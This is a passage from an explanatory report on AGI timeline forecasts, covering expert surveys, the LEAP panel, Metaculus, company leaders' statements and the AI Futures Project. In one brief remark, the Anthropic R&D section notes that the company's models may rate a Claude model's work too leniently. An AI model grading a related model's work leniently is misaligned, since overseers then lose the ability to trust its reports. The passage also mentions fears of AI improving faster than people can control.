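AI Impacts tried a third approach that avoids asking for a date. It asked how long people had worked in their area of AI, and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If someone has worked in speech recognition for *T* years and the area has covered a fraction *p*, then at the same speed the rest will take

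*T* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

If a fifth of the distance was covered in five years, the rest would take 20 more years at the same speed. The median result in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This lends some support to the earlier date, but less than it appears to, because each answer concerns one area and HLMI depends on the slowest of them. On the other hand, the calculation may overestimate the time left because it assumes constant speed, whereas 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and only 17% said it had been faster in the first.

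Some answers suggest that people misread the questions or rushed. When AI Impacts asked how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with half the funding, half the researcher effort or half of some other input, surprisingly many people answered exactly 0% or 100%. It is hard to believe that halving the funding would have made no difference or prevented all progress. Grace and her colleagues also suspected a misunderstanding.

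### What a reanalysis changes

In *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Adamczewski examined the two steps that turn the survey answers into a forecast: fitting a curve to each response and combining the curves. Both require judgement because the answers don't determine which family of curves to use or how to average them. He also released his code so that anyone can see the effect of different choices.

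His combined forecast for HLMI and FAOL is a 20% chance by 2048, while AI Impacts' published result for HLMI alone, from the same survey, is a 50% chance by 2047.

Merging the two questions accounts for only part of the difference. By 2048, AI Impacts' HLMI curve is at or slightly above 50%, and its FAOL curve is above 10%, a level it reached in 2037. Averaging the two with equal weight would give at least 30%. The rest of the difference must come from Adamczewski's other choices in fitting and combining the answers.

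Merging the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is reasonable if the two terms describe the same event, because the result then doesn't depend on which description respondents were given. But if many FAOL respondents were forecasting adoption, the merged curve mixes forecasts of two different events. Quoting a wide range of dates, as Adamczewski does, doesn't solve that problem.

### The researchers who did not answer

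About 85% of the people AI Impacts wrote to in 2023 did not take part. If their views differ from those of the people who did, the survey does not represent the field. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly argued that researchers who were not worried about AI's dangers may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. Sarma and colleagues warn more generally that expert surveys may attract too many people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

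Grace replied in the *FAQ* that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey like this. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with over 20,000 invitations was only about 10%. A more recent survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, got 4%. This is a fair defence of AI Impacts' work, but a typical response rate can still leave a large bias if the 85% who didn't respond hold different views.

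Her evidence about who dropped out is more useful. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Even the most skipped question, on when machines could do the work of an AI researcher, was answered by 90%. About 15% of those who looked at the questions, roughly 500 people, left without answering any, while more than 15,000 never looked at them. So the content of the questions drove very few people away. Most non-respondents either forgot or decided not to take part on the basis of an email about the future of AI progress.

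AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of many non-respondents and found that most groups had replied at similar rates, with two main exceptions. Women were about 66% as likely to reply as the average invitee, but made up only around a tenth of the people invited. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply, and those who replied expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. A balanced sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date, but the difference would be only about one year even if half of all the people invited had studied in Asia.

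However, two researchers of the same age, sex and country can disagree completely about AGI, and the one who finds the subject silly is probably less likely to spend 15 minutes on the survey. Grace's best evidence against this kind of bias comes from a question about the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer, 5%, as the whole sample. She does not report the same comparison for HLMI dates.

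If non-respondents would on average have given a date *d* years later than respondents, the average for everyone invited would be 0.85 × *d* years later than the survey's. For example, a ten-year difference would move the average by eight and a half years.

Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents don't reply because of their opinions, though she doubts the share is that high. If all of them thought HLMI impossible, and the other non-respondents agreed with the respondents, the estimated chance of HLMI by 2047 would fall from 50% to about 46%. That drop is much smaller than the difference between the answers to the two forms of the question. The error would be larger only if ordinary non-respondents, who were busy or never opened the email, had quite different views from the people who replied.

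## Expert panels and professional forecasters

A researcher who answers the AI Impacts survey spends about 15 minutes on it and has no stake in being right. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to get more considered answers. It pays the same people to make forecasts about AI roughly once a month for three years, and it scores the forecasts as the outcomes become known.

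### Who sits on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 AI policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute looked for people a government might consult, such as highly cited scientists, technical staff at leading AI companies and economists who publish on AI. It also let invitees recommend others.

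Of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's own lists, 280 (7%) took part. The rate was about 11% among policy researchers but only 3.5% in industry. The overall rate was lower than the 15% response to AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but the institute asked for a much bigger commitment.

Some groups were more likely to answer than others. Staff of the leading AI companies were 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who answered. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI, were 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues gave less weight to answers from over-represented groups, which hardly changed the results. But weighting can't correct for differences of opinion between people in the same group who answered and those who didn't.

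Each survey has five or six questions, and panelists explain their answers in writing. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accuracy and good explanations. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey.

The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament on world politics, so their record is in forecasting events a few months or years away. They spend the most time on the questions, a median of 90 minutes. The members of the public are mostly people who worked hard in the institute's earlier studies, and are probably more interested in forecasting than most people.

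On many questions, panelists give a range as well as a best guess, which lets Murphy and colleagues separate doubt from disagreement:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' mean forecasts

The first term would be zero if every expert were certain, even of different answers, and the second would be zero if they all gave the same range, however wide. Across the first three surveys, the two terms were almost equal, at 49% and 51% of the total. So an expert who knew what all the others believed would still be quite uncertain.

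### The panel's forecast for AGI

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. It also asked in what year this would happen, assuming that it does. Both questions used the demanding definition of AGI described earlier, a system on sale that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every desk job.

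The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, assuming agreement, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Without the condition, the experts' median is later than 2050. It takes three steps to find:

1. The overall chance by any year is the conditional chance multiplied by 0.8. For 2050 this is 0.8 × 50% = 40%.
2. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 50% / 0.8 = 62.5%.
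3. 62.5% is halfway between 50%, which the experts gave for 2050, and 75%, which they gave for 2065. If the chance rises steadily between those years, it gets there in about 2057.

| By | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

Dropping the condition changes early dates less, moving the year with a 25% chance only from about 2039 to about 2042. If the superforecasters' later years are spread out like the experts', their overall median is about 2054.

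The remaining 20% includes the chance that AGI is impossible, along with the chances of slow progress, bans, wars, and AGI existing without the panelists agreeing that it does. The panelists also had to imagine who would be voting in 2050, because LEAP is a three-year project and has no commitment to poll its members then.

The date is late partly because the experts expect about twenty years to pass between an AI that can usually do a day's programming and one that meets the LEAP standard. In the same survey, the median expert expected AI to succeed by 2030 at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. The gap is plausible if programming is unusually easy to automate, but hard to defend if AI will speed up AI research.

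The panel now expects slightly more from AI. In 2025 and 2026, panelists rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Counting only people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

The institute does not appear to have published a newer AGI forecast from the panel, so this one predates the mathematical results of autumn 2026. Those results would have surprised most panelists. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

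### Forecasting the panel instead of the world

The institute asks what panelists will say because no instrument can detect AGI, so people have to judge whether a forecast was right. It asked a similar kind of question in its first survey, with confusing results. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. The institute then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one as the best match. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, and Murphy and colleagues reported this predicted share of panelists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

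The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that this mixes up three quantities:

- the chance that progress will be rapid
- the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice
- the share of panelists who will choose "rapid"

The institute asked for the third, described the second in a footnote and reported the first in the main text.

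An example like titotal's shows how far apart they can be. Suppose Marta thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of panelists to say so. If it doesn't, she still expects 20% to say so, because people will judge the same evidence differently. The average share she expects is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

Her best answer depends on the scoring, but it isn't 23% under either of the following rules. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, as titotal says it does in LEAP, she should give the average, 36%. If the penalty grows in proportion to the error, she should give the median, which is 20% because that outcome is more likely than not.

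Reversing the calculation gives Marta's own forecast from her answer. If she had answered 23%, with the same view of her colleagues, she would have given rapid progress a probability of (23 − 20) / (90 − 20), or about 4%. The published 23% could therefore come from people who thought rapid progress very unlikely.

Few panelists probably did this arithmetic. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster admitted that he had misread it. Some people presumably gave their own probability and others guessed a share of votes, so nobody can tell what the average means.

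Yarrow Bouchard (2025) first raised the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, comparing the survey's question to asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. The answer will be close to 0% or 100%, so it seems odd to read a forecast of that percentage as a probability. However, the method works best in cases like this. If the volcanologists will be unanimous and forecasts are scored with squared penalties, someone who sees a 51% chance of an eruption should answer 51%. The method fails when observers are likely to disagree, and people disagree about AI far more than about whether a volcano has erupted.

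The institute's researchers defended the design by saying that they can pay people for accuracy only if a question has a checkable answer. They also said they trust the panel more than any single member, so they want a stubborn member to predict what the others will conclude. titotal agreed that some questions should be scoreable, but replied that one number can't separate a member's view of AI from their view of the panel. Someone who answers 50% may think an outcome has an even chance of happening and that everyone will recognise whether it did, or may think the panelists choose at random. titotal proposed asking about AI and the panel separately, and awarding prizes only on the scoreable question.

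The institute corrected the paper by early December 2025. The corrected version says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute's researchers say their main findings don't depend on this question, one of 18, and titotal agrees that the error doesn't discredit the rest.

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress, such as robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected AI to stall still had to choose that scenario, and placing it at the bottom of the scale may have made fast progress seem normal. A LEAP researcher replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

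The 2026 AGI question is better designed because panelists give a probability instead of a share of votes. But they are still forecasting when a majority will recognise AGI, not when it will exist. The LEAP standard covers every desk job, so panelists would need evidence from hundreds of occupations to be sure a system met it. Their dates may therefore be somewhat later than those they would give for AGI itself.

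### How much profession matters

Murphy and colleagues found that the differences between their four kinds of expert were small and rarely statistically significant. There was little sign that economists were more sceptical about AI, or employees of AI companies more enthusiastic, as one might expect.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues tested the same idea between October 2025 and February 2026 in a separate study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). They recruited economists from among authors in the field, members of leading departments and Nobel laureates, and other experts from AI companies and American policy institutes. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. Of the 4,866 experts contacted, 147 (3%) finished. After checking that these people fitted the intended groups, the researchers kept 69 economists, 27 AI company staff and 25 policy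 researchers. The study also included 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

Participants gave probabilities for three scenarios for AI ability by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
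| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| General public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

Karger and colleagues combined the AI company staff and policy researchers into one group, which also thought the rapid scenario the least likely. But the middle half of that group's answers for the slow scenario ran from 16.5% to 60%, a far wider gap than any between the averages in the table. These figures share a weakness with LEAP's because participants again had to judge which scenario an expert panel would pick. The 14% is also not a forecast of AGI by 2030, because the rapid scenario only has to be the closest of the three to what happens.

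The professions did differ about what powerful AI would do to the economy. Assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected annual American growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s, while the AI company staff and policy researchers expected 5.3%. Karger and colleagues calculate that experts disagree about long-run economic outcomes mainly because they disagree about AI's effects, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. An economist's forecast of ordinary growth is therefore poor evidence that they expect AGI to be far away.

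### People who follow AGI closely

Forecasters drawn to the subject by an interest in AGI give much earlier dates. In February 2026, 59 people shared their answers to a survey held before the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who lead work on risks to humanity's survival. They forecast when AI could fully automate over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each better and more cheaply than people. As in the AI Impacts survey, AI had to be capable of the work but not necessarily in use.

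Their median year was 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI and 2030 for a 25% chance. The middle half of the 50% dates ran from 2031 to 2036, and the latest was 2045. Someone who expected AGI in 2070 would have less reason to make a career of AI risk and less chance of being invited. The narrow range therefore partly reflects who was invited, and is not much evidence that the date is well known.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can register forecasts, has a similar problem, since its users choose which questions to answer. 80,000 Hours thinks that those who forecast AGI are unusually interested in AI. The site's best-known question on the subject comes from Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. A single system has to meet four conditions:

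- It passes a two-hour Turing test with expert-style probing, in which the judges can send text, pictures and sound. The wording is reproduced in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a betting site.
- It can assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, given suitable robotic hands.
- It averages at least 90% on Massive Multitask Language Understanding, with at least 75% in every subject.
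- It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems.

This definition of AGI is too strict in some ways and too lax in others. 80,000 Hours notes that robotics could keep AI from meeting it until long after AI can do most remote jobs, yet a system could meet it without being able to work independently for weeks or have a new scientific idea. The definition also requires passing a Turing test, so a company would have to build a system that pretends to be human, which most have little reason to do.

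The forecast has moved around a good deal:

| When Metaculus users forecast | Median date | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| End of October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| July 2026 | November 2030 | |
| December 2026 | April 2030 | |

The median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI was about fifty years away in 2020 and five years away by February 2025. It then moved three years later within months, but most of that change had reversed by July 2026. The latest figure, from about 1,900 forecasters, is 15 April 2030, almost the same date as in February 2025. The forecasters seem to react strongly to recent news, so a change of two or three years is weak evidence about the long run.

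Anthony (2020) asked Metaculus users to forecast an easier target in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the requirements include that a single system can explain how it works, solve school-leaving mathematics problems from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In July 2026 the median forecast was 3 September 2027. Journalists sometimes report this as the date for AGI, but a system could meet these requirements and still be useless for office work.

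### Why the dates differ by decades

Three groups gave forecasts within about three months of each other in 2026:

| Group | Event | 25% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, February | The four tests | 2029 | 2033 |
| AI safety leaders, February | Over 90% of all roles | 2030 | 2033 |
| LEAP experts, April–May, overall | Panel agrees AI can do every desk job | About 2042 | About 2057 |

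The forecasts of the AI safety leaders and the LEAP experts are about 24 years apart. With LEAP's published date of 2050, the difference appears to be only 17 years, because the condition in LEAP's question shortens the gap by seven years.

**Definition.** The safety leaders' standard includes manual jobs and LEAP's doesn't, which should make the gap smaller. One safety leader wrote that their answer would have been one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs. The other differences push LEAP's date later. A single desk job that AI can't do is enough to fail the LEAP standard, whereas the safety leaders' standard leaves out almost a tenth of all roles. LEAP also requires a product to be on sale and a majority of panelists to be convinced. Together these differences could plausibly account for several years, and perhaps many more, given that AI Impacts got answers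 69 years apart by asking about occupations instead of tasks. But Metaculus users and the safety leaders gave the same median for very different events, which suggests that wording is not the whole explanation.

**Membership.** Some groups have disagreed despite using the same definition. In 2022, 33 superforecasters answered a version of the Metaculus question and gave AGI a 25% chance by the late 2040s, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2023, a team of successful forecasters who follow AI much more closely gave it about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts must explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

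How a group was recruited seems to affect its forecasts more than its members' profession does. LEAP's experts and superforecasters have very different backgrounds, yet their answers to the same question differed by only three years. The institute recruited both groups for their credentials rather than for an interest in AGI. The early dates come from people who sought the subject out, perhaps because they knew more or because they already expected AGI soon. The same uncertainty applies to the AGI researchers polled in 2009 and 2012. Recent events slightly favour the people who sought the subject out, since Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts did.

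People with similar credentials who answer an identical question in the same month still give very different forecasts. When LEAP's experts forecast the Millennium Prize result in 2025, a quarter of them gave it a chance above 81% by 2040 and another quarter gave it less than 30%. Better wording would not have narrowed the gap, because the event was about as clear as any in AI forecasting. Better wording is also unlikely to resolve the disagreement about AGI, because experts differ on whether present methods are enough and have far less to check their opinions against.

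The 24-year gap can't be divided exactly among these causes, because neither the safety leaders nor LEAP's experts have answered the other group's question. Asking both groups both questions would take little effort and would show how much of the gap comes from the questions' wording.

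## What AI companies and forecasting groups say

The heads of the leading AI companies give earlier dates for AGI than almost any panel of experts. They have seen systems that outsiders have not, and they have more to gain from being believed. They mostly give their dates in interviews, as a range of years without a probability, so it is hard to tell how sure they are.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

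In October 2026 Demis Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal* that he expected AGI in two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). He also wants it to think originally, as 程 (2026) explains in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. His test is whether a system can rediscover Einstein's physics, which a system could fail even if it could do every desk job.

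Hassabis's dates first moved later and then much earlier. In May 2023 he expected "very capable, very general systems" within a few years (Fortune, 2023). By 2025 he usually said AGI was five to ten years away. In May 2026 he told Axios that it could take four years or less (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). In June he said three to five years, which meant mid-2029 to mid-2031, and in October he said two to three, which meant late 2028 to late 2029. Part of that drop is only time passing, but in calendar dates the early end of his range still moved about eight months earlier and the late end about twenty. Hunt (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, notes that he did not name the technical progress that changed his mind.

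Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote with two colleagues in May 2023 that AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. In January 2025 he was confident that OpenAI knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", according to Fortune (2025). By July 2026 he was claiming the singularity had arrived, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In August he expected that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system that could be called AGI, according to Ledge.ai's *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026).

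Days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he thought GPT-6 Astra, which the company was releasing, already qualified as AGI, whereas its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected AGI within months. Constantin's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) gives the company's definition of AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which is vaguer than the definition in its charter. Altman has also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

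OpenAI's forecasts are more useful when they name a job that AI will be able to do. In October 2025, Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set goals of building an AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki added that superintelligence might be less than a decade away. According to Ledge.ai, Altman thought Astra had reached the level of an intern by August 2026.

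Altman is more cautious about how quickly AI will change the economy. In an August 2026 interview that 虎嗅网 summarised in *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), he said that when GPT-4 came out in 2023, he expected it to upend the software industry quickly. He now thinks companies and people change their habits more slowly than he expected. He still copies and pastes from his emails, although OpenAI's agent could do it for him.

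### Anthropic, Meta and Chinese companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI", by which he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. In October 2024 he wrote that it could come as early as 2026, and in January 2026 that it might be only one to two years away but could take considerably longer. In an October 2026 round-up, 程 still gives Amodei's date as 2026 or 2027. Amodei's earliest forecast, from August 2023, was for a much weaker system, one that would seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December 2025 that AI would be able to do most white-collar work in two to three years.

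Meta's leaders have not given a date. Mark Zuckerberg made general intelligence the company's goal in January 2024 and wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight". A year later Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, wrote that the leading companies were "very close" to AI that could outdo the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

The best-known statements by heads of Chinese companies are older and mostly vaguer. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that AGI might take two, five or ten years but would come within our lifetimes. Robin Li of Baidu said the same year that an AI as smart as a person was more than ten years off. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty but gave no date. All three spoke before the progress of 2026 and may have changed their minds.

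| Person | Earlier date | Latest date | What the latest date is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | 2030–2035 (said in 2025) | Late 2028 to late 2029 | All human cognitive abilities |
| Altman | Possibly by 2033 (said in 2023) | End of 2026 | An internal system one could call AGI |
| Amodei | 2026 at the earliest (said in 2024) | 2026 or 2027 | Nobel-level ability in most fields |
| Liang | None | 2026–2034 (said in 2024) | AGI, undefined |
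| Li | None | After 2034 (said in 2024) | An AI as smart as a person |

### When the word was worth money

Until April 2026, OpenAI had a financial reason to be careful with the term AGI. Its partnership with Microsoft, which began in 2019, gave Microsoft commercial rights to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

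The charter's definition of AGI was too loose for a contract. The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to earn its earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total. This criterion is easier to measure but has little to do with intelligence. A popular product that could do only a few things might earn that much, and a human-level system might not if competitors sold equally good ones cheaply.

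In October 2025, OpenAI announced a new agreement with Microsoft under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, which is presumably why they wanted a panel.

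Six months later, the companies removed the trigger. The payments now run to 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", according to OpenAI (2026), and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence until 2032. A little over four months after the change, Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Siegler (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that when they asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. The timing supports him, since OpenAI's leaders began to say that AGI had arrived only after the claim stopped having legal consequences.

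OpenAI's charter still promises that if a safety-conscious project with similar values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. If Amodei's predicted dates are right, Anthropic might already qualify, but OpenAI decides whether a rival's values are close enough to its own.

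### What employees say

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warns that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone can understand or control. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. They include Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki, Zhao and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, as well as senior people at Google.

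The statement gives no date, probability or definition of AGI, and the signatories are probably a minority of the companies' staff. It is still good evidence that concern about very fast progress is common among people who build these systems at rival companies. Some signatories' comments also suggest that progress is hard to predict even for people who see unreleased models. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI at Google, called the recent pace "a shock". His colleague Stephanie Chan wrote that progress keeps surprising her however often she updates her predictions.

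### How much AI research is already automatic

The companies care about automating AI research because it could speed up everything else. If AI systems can design better AI systems, each generation might arrive sooner than the last. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, but coding is only one part of research. People also decide what to try, design the experiments and work out what the results mean.

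Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's models, which may rate a Claude model's work too leniently. It also depends on whether a day of routine testing counts as much as a day of inventing a new training method.

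Two data points are too few to show where the trend is going. If Claude's share keeps growing by 25 percentage points every six months, it will be about 51% in February 2027 and reach 100% a year later. If it instead follows an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, it will be about 92% in February 2027, taking the February 2026 figure as 1%. Either way, the last few percent may be much harder to automate than the first 26%.

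Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, thinks Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it did historically. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, with the rest coming from other causes, such as more staff or more chips.

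Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. That fits a multiplicative reading of METR's figures, because 2^0.8 is about 1.7. The speed-up would be about 1.2 with METR's low figure of 1.3, and about 2.4 with its high figure of 3.

Speeding up progress 1.7-fold requires much more than a 1.7-fold gain in each employee's output, because experiments also need computing power, and AI assistance doesn't create more chips. For example, if progress grew only as the square root of the work done, staff would have to do 2.9 times as much work to make progress 1.7 times as fast.

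### The AI Futures Project's forecast

Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. On 10 November 2026, its authors forecast that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. An AI company would choose a SAR working alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

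They also gave a 35–65% chance, depending on the author, that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They call this Top-Expert-Dominating AI, meaning AI that beats the best human experts at virtually every task. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. News reports from early 2026 said the group expected superintelligence in 2034, but that forecast is now outdated.

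The group had been much less confident three months earlier. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave their dates for an easier milestone, the Automated Coder. This is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Author | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
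|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The simplest of their August methods starts from how much AI speeds up programmers, which they call uplift. An uplift of 2 means that programmers work twice as fast with AI. The method assumes that the part above 1 doubles at regular intervals:

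*u*(*t*) = 1 + (*u*₀ − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

- *u*(*t*) is the uplift after *t* months.
- *u*₀ is today's uplift, which Kokotajlo put at 2.
- *d* is the doubling time, which he put at five months.

He thought an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part of the uplift above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

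The forecasters acknowledge that the public evidence for these inputs is poor. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4, but employees of an AI company probably overestimate it. Starting from 1.2 would move the date from May 2028 to May 2029, and starting from 4 would move it to September 2027. The doubling time matters more. If it were ten months instead of five, the Automated Coder would not arrive until early 2030.

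Kokotajlo based his doubling time partly on Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. He argues that the growth can be real even if employees exaggerate, as long as they don't exaggerate more each time. This is reasonable, but employees may well have become more enthusiastic as the models improved.

METR's estimate was the biggest single reason for the change in November. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn it and other evidence into a date for SAR:

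| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
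| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming AI can keep improving itself through software alone | 2027 |
| The group's full model, restricted to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The full model simulates many possible futures with different assumptions. To get the February date, the authors kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Very few met that condition, and even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by then was less than 4%. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 moved the date later.

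This surprise is a reason to doubt both the model and METR's estimate. Suppose an estimate this high would turn up 80% of the time if the speed-up were real, and 10% of the time if it were not. The probability that the speed-up is real would then rise from 4% to only 25%. These two rates are invented, and the forecasters can reply that they no longer trust the original 4%. But if their model was badly wrong about November, its remaining simulations are a weak basis for a forecast of February.

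Not all of the other methods depend on the model, and most give 2027. However, several use figures from Anthropic or its employees, so a mistake in those figures could shift several dates together. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would change their main conclusions. They could not reach firm conclusions about why the model had been wrong.

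In August, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was January 2030, but by November he expected SAR, a harder milestone, in 2027. His forecast moved by more than two years in three months, largely because of one report, and it could easily move back. The group wants an industry-wide pause in developing the most advanced AI, followed by an international agreement, and early dates make that case more urgent. This doesn't show that the forecast is wrong, and the group published enough of its reasoning for others to check it.

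### Critics of the early dates

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that "generally smarter than humans" doesn't specify what the system must be smarter at. Their criticisms count heavily against Brockman's claim that AGI has arrived, but much less against a forecast that it will arrive in two or three years.

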